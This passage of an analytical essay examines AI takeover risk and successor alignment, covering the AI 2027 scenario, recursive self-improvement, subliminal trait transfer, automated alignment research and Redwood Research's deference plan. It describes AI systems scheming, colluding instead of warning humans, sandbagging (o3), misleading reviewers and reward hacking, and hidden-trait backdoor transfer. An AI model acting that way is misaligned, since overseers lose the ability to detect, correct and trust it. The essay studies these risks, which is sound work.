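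Rival AI systems may also make a deal. In the race ending, the Chinese system is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it bargains with Agent-5 instead of warning anyone. Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that he expects one to five companies, each with one to three leading models running as perhaps a million copies. That would leave about ten models making almost every decision, few enough to reach an agreement. Agreement seems easier if all ten are misaligned than if even two or three would report the offer.

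Close competition also makes it harder for a company to stop. The committee kept Agent-4 running because a rival was two months behind. Companies only weeks apart would find stopping even harder, unless they could all stop together.

### Slower progress and visible failures

In AI 2027, about two months pass between the arrival of Agent-4 and the arrival of Agent-5. At 65% of that pace, the gap would be about three months, and the extra month would hardly help. OpenAI needed more than two months to stop the Hugging Face agents, even though they were barely hiding.

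A much larger slowdown would matter more. In the scenario, Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic progress about 50 times, so two months of its work would take more than eight years at the ordinary rate. Greenblatt said in his 2025 interview that AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computing power to run experiments. His median guess was a speed-up of about 20 times, lasting some months or years, but he gave a one in four chance that progress would be little or no faster than before. He also thought people might keep meaningful control through the early stages of automation if they slowed it down somewhat. Eight years would help little if people spent them reading Agent-4's summaries, but they could use the time to test each model at length before it built the next, and to develop monitors that don't come from the system they are monitoring.

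A dangerous model might also fail in public before it became good at hiding that it was dangerous. In Veld's version, an AI system removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The system had identified the risk but not reported it. Its developer then more than doubles the share of computing power it devotes to safety, and Congress requires companies to submit their models for government testing. In the race ending, no such accident happens, and people grow more trusting of AI as predicted disasters repeatedly fail to occur.

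The real events of 2026 support Veld here, since the Hugging Face agents were much weaker than Agent-4 and failed in public. But developers can respond to a visible failure by fixing only the part they can see. Veld's fictional company finds that cheating seemed to fall largely because its models had become better at hiding it. The AI Futures Project also thinks it very plausible that nobody would have caught a system like Agent-4.

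### Whether AI systems would repair themselves

With more time, AI systems might notice and correct their own faults, so people would not have to find every failure. The *If Anyone Builds It* website replies that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw. A serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't usually become kinder. An AI that doesn't care about people probably doesn't wish that it did, so it has no reason to add that concern when it redesigns itself. It might even remove good traits that its developers had instilled, and years of their work on its goals could be lost in an afternoon. In an example from *If Anyone Builds It*, an AI might replace something like human curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

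Agent-4 does much the same when it turns its tangled circuits into orderly code. It regards the Spec as an annoying set of regulations, so it builds Agent-5 without them and considers this a repair.

The reply is convincing for a system like Agent-4 but less so for one like Agent-3, which has absorbed some of the intended goals and isn't hostile. As the website says, some people become kinder as they resolve their inner conflicts, and an AI with partly good goals might likewise resolve its conflicts in favour of the good ones. It might also resolve them in favour of looking good, which months of training had rewarded. OpenBrain's tests couldn't show which Agent-3 would do, and Agent-3 probably couldn't have predicted it either. A developer therefore can't count self-correction towards the 0.20 chance of repair in the third sum unless it has separate evidence about which goals the system would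 keep.

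## Experiments with AI systems that train, repair and study other AI systems

No company has reported letting an AI system build its successor without human help, so nobody can measure how often a chain of AI systems building their successors, like the one in AI 2027, goes wrong. But researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research, whether models pass hidden traits to each other, and how well one model repairs another's faults. These results bear on b, the chance that those in charge build or permit a stronger system, and on m, the chance that this system takes over.

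### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). In a post that September, Anthropic said the share had been under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. The ratings behind these figures may be too generous because Anthropic used its own models to make them.

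The speed-up from this can be quite small. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast, because the work people still do would limit the pace. At Anthropic, human review of code had already become the new bottleneck by June, according to The Decoder. However, AI also helps people with much of the work it doesn't lead.

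METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, tried to measure the overall effect of AI use on Anthropic's progress. It worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, results from unreleased models, and information on training and computing power. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was about double, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that share.

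The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. The comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

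Some employees thought the effect was far larger. In informal polls in October, a few said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR had already warned about such answers in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed Anthropic's February risk report, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated. The November study found something like this acceleration while Anthropic's researchers were still using their models mainly as assistants.

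The AI systems of 2026 are therefore non-foomy in the sense that they improve slowly and people do much of the work. They can clearly help improve AI, and do so when asked. METR concluded that they could not yet make the most important contributions to training on their own, but it saw signs that this might change soon.

### What would make the loop sustain itself

A doubled pace could be a single gain or the start of a foom. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes them by whether a system helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work. It counts the process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue from one successor to the next. A faster pace isn't enough to show this, because a company can also speed up by adding people and computers while each improvement gets harder to find.

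Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the question as a condition that companies could measure. Let A be algorithmic efficiency. If A triples, developers need only a third of the computing power to train an equally capable model. A higher A affects the pace of further discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and more efficient training produces more capable AI systems, which help with the research. The loop sustains itself if

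s + p·q > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when A rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from AI. A 1% rise in A also raises AI capability by q%, and each 1% rise in capability raises the pace of discovery by p%. The condition assumes that nobody adds researchers or computing power.

If the sum is 0.5, doubling A multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Since A has doubled, its growth rate falls by 29%, and progress gradually dies out unless people add something. If the sum is 1.2, doubling A multiplies the pace by 2.30, and the growth rate rises by 15%. In this model, an intelligence explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, because ideas can become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Good thought it would follow "unquestionably".

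Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points, and that efficiency has roughly tripled whenever research effort tripled. So the loop sustains itself if seven extra points make AI systems useful enough to triple research effort again, which means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

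The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and made them four times as productive 16 points later, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). At that rate, a gain of seven points would less than double research effort.

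Cunningham and colleagues think that four times is very likely too high, and labour is only one part of research, so the true average may be well below 9%. But that average covers more than a year, and the return per point has probably been rising, so the most recent points could be worth much more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

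A loop that can't sustain itself can still have a large effect. Suppose that each 1% of progress makes AI useful enough to add another 0.5%, which adds another 0.25%, and so on. The total is 2%, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without the loop. METR found a speed-up of about this size, although its data don't show that the loop has exactly this strength. If each step added 0.8 times as much as the one before, the total would be 5%, and at 0.9 it would be 10%. Just below the threshold at which the loop would sustain itself, a modest change in this fraction makes a great difference, as in Yudkowsky's uranium pile.

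Several bottlenecks could keep the return down. AI systems may be good at carrying out experiments but poor at choosing them, or research may need more computing power than companies have. AI may also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, training still costs 55% of what it did before. Even if that process became free, the cost would only halve, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other too. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, most likely in work that is easy to check.

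There is also evidence that many new algorithms help mainly when developers use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays fixed, better algorithms cannot raise capability above T².

That would give people a way to lower b, because a limit on training hardware would eventually stop a loop that runs on software alone. But this works only if those in charge want to keep the limit. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing power, and this economic loop can accelerate AI progress even if the software loop is too weak to do so. AI systems that ran companies and ministries would control both loops.

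### Traits that pass through clean data

A successor may inherit its maker's traits even if nobody can find those traits in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with models whose parameters anyone can download.

The researchers instruct a model to love cats. This model, the teacher, then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers, keep 10,000 of the rest, and train a student on them. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about cats. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each. The student may now name cats far more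 often than before, although the answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

The usual explanation depends on teacher and student starting with nearly the same parameters. Training changes a model's parameters a little at a time, and the changes that make the student imitate the teacher's numbers then point partly in the same direction as those that would make it love cats. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) attributes this explanation to Cloud and colleagues, whose argument covered a single step of training. It also points out the danger for developers that a student could inherit misalignment from a dataset that contains no misaligned answers.

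The transfer seems to require a teacher and student that share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two different models, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. With OLMo as the teacher, Qwen named tigers in 2.6% of its answers after training, down from 8.4% before. None of the other combinations showed a clear transfer either.

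*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, but even with a shared starting point, the strength of the effect varied with the trait, the task and the model. Qwen showed a larger effect than Gemma, and Ministral showed essentially none.

Nief and colleagues go further and call the effect an artefact of LoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed for training by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of new ones. For a 4,000 by 4,000 grid of parameters, a LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions that open each conversation. One student named wolves in about 50% of its answers when it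 had the same instructions as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training.

This makes subliminal learning look like an unreliable way for an AI system to shape its successor. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks and treats it as a general phenomenon. Its main concern is traits that nobody has thought to test for, since these can pass both the filters and the tests.

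*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how training on a teacher with one of 30 traits affects all the others, and found that related traits tend to be passed on together. Its experiments cover only open models with the same starting point. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer who finds one inherited trait should also check for related ones.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model with a hidden preference score a student model's answers, and the student picked up the preference from the scores alone. The transfer disappeared when they removed the difference in scores. They detected no transfer from a judge that had the same preference but was built on a different model. In a laboratory where AI systems do most of the work, older models will often grade newer ones, so transfer through scores may be harder to avoid than transfer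 through shared text.

These experiments suggest that the danger depends on how a company makes successors to its AI systems. They give most reason to expect a successor to inherit traits from its maker undetected when both are trained from the same starting model. A successor trained from a new starting model seems much less exposed, and a judge with different origins may be safer than an older model from the same family. However, most of these experiments concern small preferences, such as a student naming wolves more often, which is far from pursuing its teacher's long-term goals.

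### Repairing faults that have a test

Successors can also benefit from the AI systems that make them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults out of smaller models. The researchers chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how people measure success.

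For each fault, five copies of Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score from a separate program. The copies could read each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not teach the smaller model to imitate a stronger one. The researchers threw out any method that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities.

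The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect 1. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method that failed to improve one test scored zero. Requiring improvement on every test matters because methods developed against a single test didn't carry over to others.

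For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of the gains also appeared in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor called Petri.

The study also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 human researchers. The researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

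Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them. The agents also had many more attempts. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so their score is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. A fairer conclusion is that agents can cheaply find many promising methods for people to refine. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150.

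Another experiment comes closer to successor alignment. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

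This is encouraging for m, but less so than the two percentages suggest. The early version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same kind of audit score that the researchers then reported. And the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning that teaches a model other tasks.

### Research without a score to improve

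Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what counted as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

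They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, although most of the specialists the study surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in endless errors. But the agents lacked judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

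The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers found many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. There is some sign elsewhere that AI judgement is improving. In Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But making one good decision is easier than noticing, three days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

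Both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the results differ from Chen's mostly because the tasks differed. Chen's agents could be wrong a hundred times and still make progress because a program could score each attempt, while Kirgis's agents had to judge their own progress and did so badly. This may also limit b for now, because a company can't hand over the whole job of designing a stronger system to agents that drop their best ideas within hours. But nobody knows how much of that job needs open-ended research and how much is improving known scores.

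### Models that judge their own kind

The chain in AI 2027 breaks when Agent-4 sides with the system it built. A model that judges the work of its own copies too leniently would be a milder form of the same problem. The experiments with Opus 4.8 offer some indirect evidence on this, because copies of the model checked one another.

In Kirgis's study, the agent sent its drafts to a reviewer running within the same system. The reviewer saw only the finished paper and accepted none of the drafts across fifteen rounds. It evidently wasn't lenient towards another AI's work, though a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same result. Both agents were less even-handed, giving too much weight to the verdict of one outside reviewing tool that was more favourable than the others.

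Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 look for cheating in the work of its own copies. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve the method. Opus 4.8 does therefore report its copies, but it's unknown how many cases it missed, and the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

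A model could also favour its own goals when it trains another. Salib's cautious AI would favour successors that share its goals, and Sonnet 5 had a chance to influence a more capable model. The audit could show whether that model became more honest or less power-seeking, but it was not designed to detect whether the model had also come to resemble Sonnet 5 in ways nobody measured.

Sonnet 5 wouldn't have needed a motive to do that. Kim and Choi's judge passed on its preference simply by scoring answers. Whether a model shapes its successor deliberately or by accident makes little difference to m, but it does matter for the remedy, because a model that has no motive to protect its goals may help people find and remove what it passed on.

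### Faults that nobody can test for yet

Chen's agents succeeded in fixing faults that people had already named, studied and turned into tests. A more capable system may have faults that earlier models didn't have, or had too weakly for anyone to bother measuring. The agents would have no test score to improve for these faults. Somebody would first have to notice the fault and work out what evidence would reveal it, which is the kind of open-ended research that Kirgis's agents did badly.

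Feedback is also slower for the faults that matter most. Half an hour of training is enough to test a fix for flattery, but a tendency that appears only after an agent has worked for several days needs long and expensive runs, and perhaps many of them if it is rare. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations. That might work for faults that grow gradually, but the model would have little to learn from if a fault were entirely new.

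Repairing the known faults could make unknown faults harder to see. Developers often discover a deeper problem because a model does something visibly wrong, as the Hugging Face agents did. If automated researchers remove the visible behaviour but not its cause, people lose that warning. Chen's unseen tests and open-ended audits give some protection, but they covered the same ten faults.

The earlier invented numbers can illustrate how much the benefit of automated research depends on the share of the danger from testable faults. With people in charge, m was 0.3 and the total takeover risk, R, was 0.26. Suppose automated researchers remove three quarters of the danger from testable faults and none of the rest.

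| Share of m from testable faults | m after repair | R after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| One third | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| One tenth | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The same repairs help a lot in the first row and very little in the last, and a developer who looked only at test scores couldn't tell which row applied. Good scores may also make people more willing to build the next system. If b rose from 0.8 to 0.95 because the tests looked reassuring, the total in the last row would be 0.28, higher than before the repairs.

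## A plan to defer to AI systems: Redwood Research's proposal

In the experiments with automated research, people could throw away whatever the AI systems got wrong. Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 post for Redwood Research is about a later stage, when people can no longer check most of the work. He proposes deference, by which he means that developers then deliberately let AI systems do nearly all of it, including aligning their successors, managing dangers from outside and choosing the strategy.

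Milder versions of the idea are common. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic plan to use AI systems for alignment research, as do several researchers who have published their own plans. Under Greenblatt's proposal, AI systems would also decide what to build and when.

The AI systems he would put in charge would at first have roughly the ability of the best human experts. He doesn't expect AI to stay at that level, so part of these systems' job would be to bring people safely through a very fast rise in capability, if one happens.

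### Why defer, and to which systems

Greenblatt gives two reasons for deferring to AI systems. As they improve, a developer that insists on human decisions falls further behind one that doesn't. And beyond some level of ability, people can no longer rely on "control", the safeguards that stop a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. He would much rather have more time for safety work, and he thinks deferring in a rush carries huge risks. If nobody can get that time, he thinks a rushed handover is probably the best option left, but he doesn't argue for this. A developer might even defer when it expects the handover to go badly, because it thinks the next company would do worse. Companies use the same reasoning to justify racing, and it can be used to justify almost any level of risk.

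He would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over safety research and strategy. More capable systems are more likely to be scheming, which means pretending to share the developers' aims to gain power later. Their work is also harder to check. Weaker systems are easier to contain while people prepare the handover.

Weaker systems would probably be fast enough, too. Suppose people need three months to make the handover safe, and the systems then have to do work that would take humans 20 months. At 20 times human speed, the systems need one month, for a total of four. At 500 times human speed, they need about a day, for a total of just over three months. Making the systems 25 times as fast shortens the whole process by only about a quarter, because the human preparation still takes three months.

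Greenblatt worries that developers will instead keep training stronger models while putting off the handover, because handing over sounds scarier than building a more powerful AI. He would welcome them slowing down to prepare, but delaying preparation while capability rises gives them the dangers of a stronger system without the benefits.

But the minimum may be high. Choosing a strategy involves learning from very little evidence, as the best human experts do. A system that learned that efficiently from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime might soon become much more capable than any human. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident. If deference does require it, people could not keep a merely human-level system in charge for long, because any system good enough for the job would already be close to a foom.

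### What the systems would have to do

The systems would have to deal with other people's AI as well as their own successors. Greenblatt lists misaligned systems at rival companies, hostile states, terrorists, and AI that ruins people's ability to find out what is true. Some remedies are cooperative, such as publishing better alignment methods for rivals to use. In general, though, he expects the systems would have to stay ahead of their rivals, either by slowing them down or by advancing faster themselves.

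Greenblatt's systems might therefore have to build a more capable system before they were sure it was aligned, if nothing else could stop something worse in time. Salib's cautious AI would wait until it had solved alignment. Because Greenblatt's systems may not be able to wait, b in the earlier sum could be close to 1. His plan reduces the danger mainly by lowering m, since it aims to make the stronger systems less likely to take over.

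Judging when to take such a step is the hardest part, because nobody learns until much later whether the decision was right. Greenblatt suggests aiming for the judgement of the top human safety experts. He names Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares as examples of people whose judgement would probably suffice. These four disagree widely. Soares considers ruin very likely, while Kaplan helped to found a company that builds frontier AI, so a system that reasoned like Soares and one that reasoned like Kaplan might make opposite decisions about whether to continue.

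Greenblatt replies that experiments could settle many of these disagreements once there is enough labour to run them. He thinks worse judgement within this range would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work five times slower, but would not greatly increase the danger if the systems had a moderate amount of time. That is a reasonable answer for a project with years to spare, but a fivefold delay could be fatal if the work has to be done in a rush.

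The systems would also have to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, retraining and shutdown. They would follow the orders of some group of people, be honest with them, and stop later systems from manipulating them. People would still make the long-run decisions, such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt leaves open which people would have this role, but mentions part of the American government as one possibility. Under this plan, people would therefore trust the systems almost completely and let them make most decisions, but some people would keep the right to overrule them.

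### The Basin of Good Deference

Greenblatt hopes the first systems will be aligned and wise enough to improve their successors in both respects, though nobody expects them to be perfect. He says a system is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it would make later systems more aligned, wiser and better at managing the situation, without causing a catastrophe itself or building something that does.

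Greenblatt takes the idea from an older one, the basin of corrigibility. A system that really wants its makers to be able to correct it will help them find where they can't. Greenblatt's plan also requires good judgement, because a willing but foolish system could still move too fast or misjudge a rival. That judgement has to improve with each generation, probably by more than ordinary work on capability would improve it.

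A made-up rule shows why the starting point matters so much. Let e measure how flawed a system is, from 0 for perfect to 1 for disastrous, and suppose that flawed systems are also worse at finding flaws in their successors, so that

next e = e² / 0.2

The edge of the basin is at e = 0.2. A system that starts just below it, at 0.19, produces successors at 0.18, 0.16, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.04, while one that starts just above it, at 0.21, produces successors at 0.22, 0.24, 0.30, 0.44 and 0.95. A test that measures e to within 0.03 could not tell the two systems apart at the start, and they would still look fairly similar two generations later.

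Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. If there were no basin, people could still defer to AI systems on other tasks but not on making further deference safe, and they would need a different long-term plan.

Staying in the basin also takes extra effort, which Greenblatt calls the "deference-goodness tax" and measures relative to the effort of reaching the same level of capability. The tax could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working at every level, or it could be ten times the effort of the capability work.

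The tax can be expressed as a delay. Suppose a company could reach a decisive level of capability in three months if it ignored safety, and its nearest rival will reach that level in four. If the company uses the same resources for safety and capability work, one after the other, a tax of one third adds a month and uses up its whole lead. A tax of 100% adds three months, so the systems would have to gain two more months by slowing their rivals or persuading them to wait. If safety work took ten times the resources of capability work, the project would take 33 months.

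Greenblatt expects the tax to fall as AI improves, because he thinks alignment research depends more on thinking, and less on computing power, than capability research does. AI systems make thinking abundant. Chen and colleagues worried instead that slow feedback on rare or long-term faults would cause alignment to fall behind. Both could be right about different parts of alignment research.

### What the 90% covers

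Given a good start, Greenblatt thinks the systems have a "pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He imagines up to hundreds of thousands of copies, each working at perhaps 50 times human speed, so each copy could do more than four years of continuous human work in a month.

The question mark is his, and the figure covers only what happens after the good start. For most of the post, he assumes developers have already made sure the first systems aren't scheming. He also assumes that nobody has tampered with their training, that outsiders can't hijack them, and that they don't behave differently just because they notice they are being tested.

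The plan's total risk therefore has to include the chance of a bad start. Suppose a bad start always ends in a takeover, and a good one does so 10% of the time. If a bad start has a 5% chance, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or about 0.15. If it has a 30% chance, the total is 0.37. The invented figure for people in charge was 0.255, so the plan is less risky only if the chance of a bad start is below about 17%.

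The likely cause of a bad start depends on the developer. On the default path, Greenblatt expects somewhat more of the risk to come from systems that aren't wise, competent or aligned enough than from schemers. For a developer that tries hard and has months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk is scheming. He also expects commercial pressure to push developers to solve a reasonable share of the other problems, since customers want systems that do difficult work well. Customers have no such reason to demand protection against scheming, because a patient schemer looks at least as good as an honest system.

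### Testing for a good start

Even if the AI systems were not scheming, developers would need evidence that the systems do well on tasks nobody can grade. Greenblatt suggests that developers could keep a well-explored field, such as string theory, out of a system's training data and see whether the system makes sensible progress in it from scratch. They could also ask the system to reproduce organisations' unpublished alignment research, or give it an easy chance to cheat, which should expose simple faults quickly.

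He would also train versions of a system with weaker supervision, then measure how much worse they behave on tasks that the supervisors could not check. If behaviour hardly changes as supervision weakens, it may also hold up on work that no human can supervise. If it gets steadily worse, the developers can estimate how bad it will be after the handover.

The length of the work is a smaller obstacle to testing than it seems. If the systems will have five months in charge, a one-month trial covers a fifth of that time, and systems working at 50 times human speed would do about four years of work in it. Greenblatt considers judging that work the main difficulty, because in some fields people may need years to check a project that took years to do. He expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months for it, which is when his plan is most likely to be needed.

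### Clymer's small steps

Josh Clymer, also of Redwood Research, makes a more optimistic argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in their book that nobody can predict what an AI system will do once it is far more intelligent and powerful than it was in training. Clymer answers that this increase can be spread over several generations of AI systems. People build a system about as capable as themselves, and that system builds a slightly more capable one. The first AI system therefore faces nearly the same problem as its makers did, and could use the methods that worked on it.

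It would also have far more labour. Clymer imagines 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed. In three months they would do 25,000 researcher-years of work. But each copy would have the equivalent of only two and a half years to build on its own results, and Clymer grants that this may matter if alignment research has to be done one step at a time. The systems might arrange a short pause to give themselves more time.

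In a second version of the argument, the first systems don't have to be trustworthy with great power. Clymer thinks few people are, and recalls a seemingly kind college friend who said that, given the chance, he would kill everyone and replace them with a substance that experiences maximum pleasure. Developers only need the first system to reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month projects, then ask that system to build one they can trust with leadership and diplomacy. Clymer calls this a "basin of instruction following".

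A weaker system can train a stronger one in at least two ways. Many agents that can handle 12-month projects could together grade one 24-month project. They could also give the stronger system forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers, which would let them recognise good forecasts they could not have made.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider this kind of plan in their book and reject it. They argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment, and that nobody could trust one smart enough to do so. Clymer doesn't think the work requires an AI that capable. He sees no strong reason to expect a system that has learned to follow instructions on year-long projects to disobey on similar ones.

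One commenter on Clymer's post argued that an agent able to run a year of original research would probably be able to reason about anything, including why it is doing the research and what it would do with unlimited power. The project would look the same as before, but the agent's view of its own situation would have changed. Another commenter said that each level of capability brings a different kind of problem. A method that stops a model from inventing facts, for example, doesn't do much to stop it from flattering people. He compared alignment with computer security, where engineers never run out of holes to fix because new features keep adding more.

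The comparison with security is a good reply to the claim that small steps are enough, because a successor only slightly more capable than its maker can still be the first one able to deceive it. Small steps do help with faults that grow gradually, since each generation can anticipate them. Neither side has measured how much of the danger is gradual.

Clymer's critics also cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as deliberately doing badly to keep its abilities. Training reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Clymer answered that rare scheming is less dangerous because, in his experience, models that scheme only rarely tend to report each other. As far as METR could find, the Hugging Face agents didn't alert any human, but nobody had asked them to watch each other. Opus 4.8 did report its own copies when Chen and colleagues assigned it to monitor them. Clymer's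 answer may therefore hold for systems assigned to monitor others, but probably not for systems that merely happen to see another one misbehave.

### Work that looks right but is not

An AI system can fail without planning to deceive anyone. A commenter on Clymer's post recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to position itself so that it only seemed to be holding the ball, because this was easier and the human judges couldn't tell the difference. Similarly, an AI system that learns from human ratings of alignment research could learn to write arguments that convince the raters, whether or not they are correct.

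More labour doesn't solve this problem. Suppose AI systems propose 100 alignment methods, of which 10 work. If reviewers accept 90% of the good methods and 20% of the bad ones, they accept 9 good methods and 18 bad ones, so two thirds of the methods they accept don't work. If the systems propose 1,000 methods of the same quality, the reviewers accept 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, which is the same proportion. But if the reviewers accept only 2% of the bad methods in the original 100, more than four fifths of the methods they accept work. In this example, better judgement about alignment, which people lack, helps more than ten times as many ideas.

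This objection applies even if Greenblatt is right to set scheming aside. He accepts that developers may end up with a system that has learned to imitate human judgement, including its mistakes. He proposes studying how systems behave when their supervisors are deliberately made worse, which might at least reveal the problem. If it did, developers would know not to defer to the system yet, but they would still need a better way to train it.

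Critics conclude that the plan saves no work, because handing over safely requires solving the hard parts of aligning a superintelligence. People would have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad and build an initial AI system whose successors also stay aligned, and if they could do both, they would hardly need the handover.

The conclusion goes too far. People would have to align only one system near their own level, perhaps with methods that would fail on anything much smarter, and they could contain it while they tested it at length. That is easier than aligning a superintelligence directly, and people could do it without knowing everything that later systems will discover. But the critics are right that the first system has to be good at the task people are worst at judging, because developers who defer to it may not get the chance to see the results and replace it.

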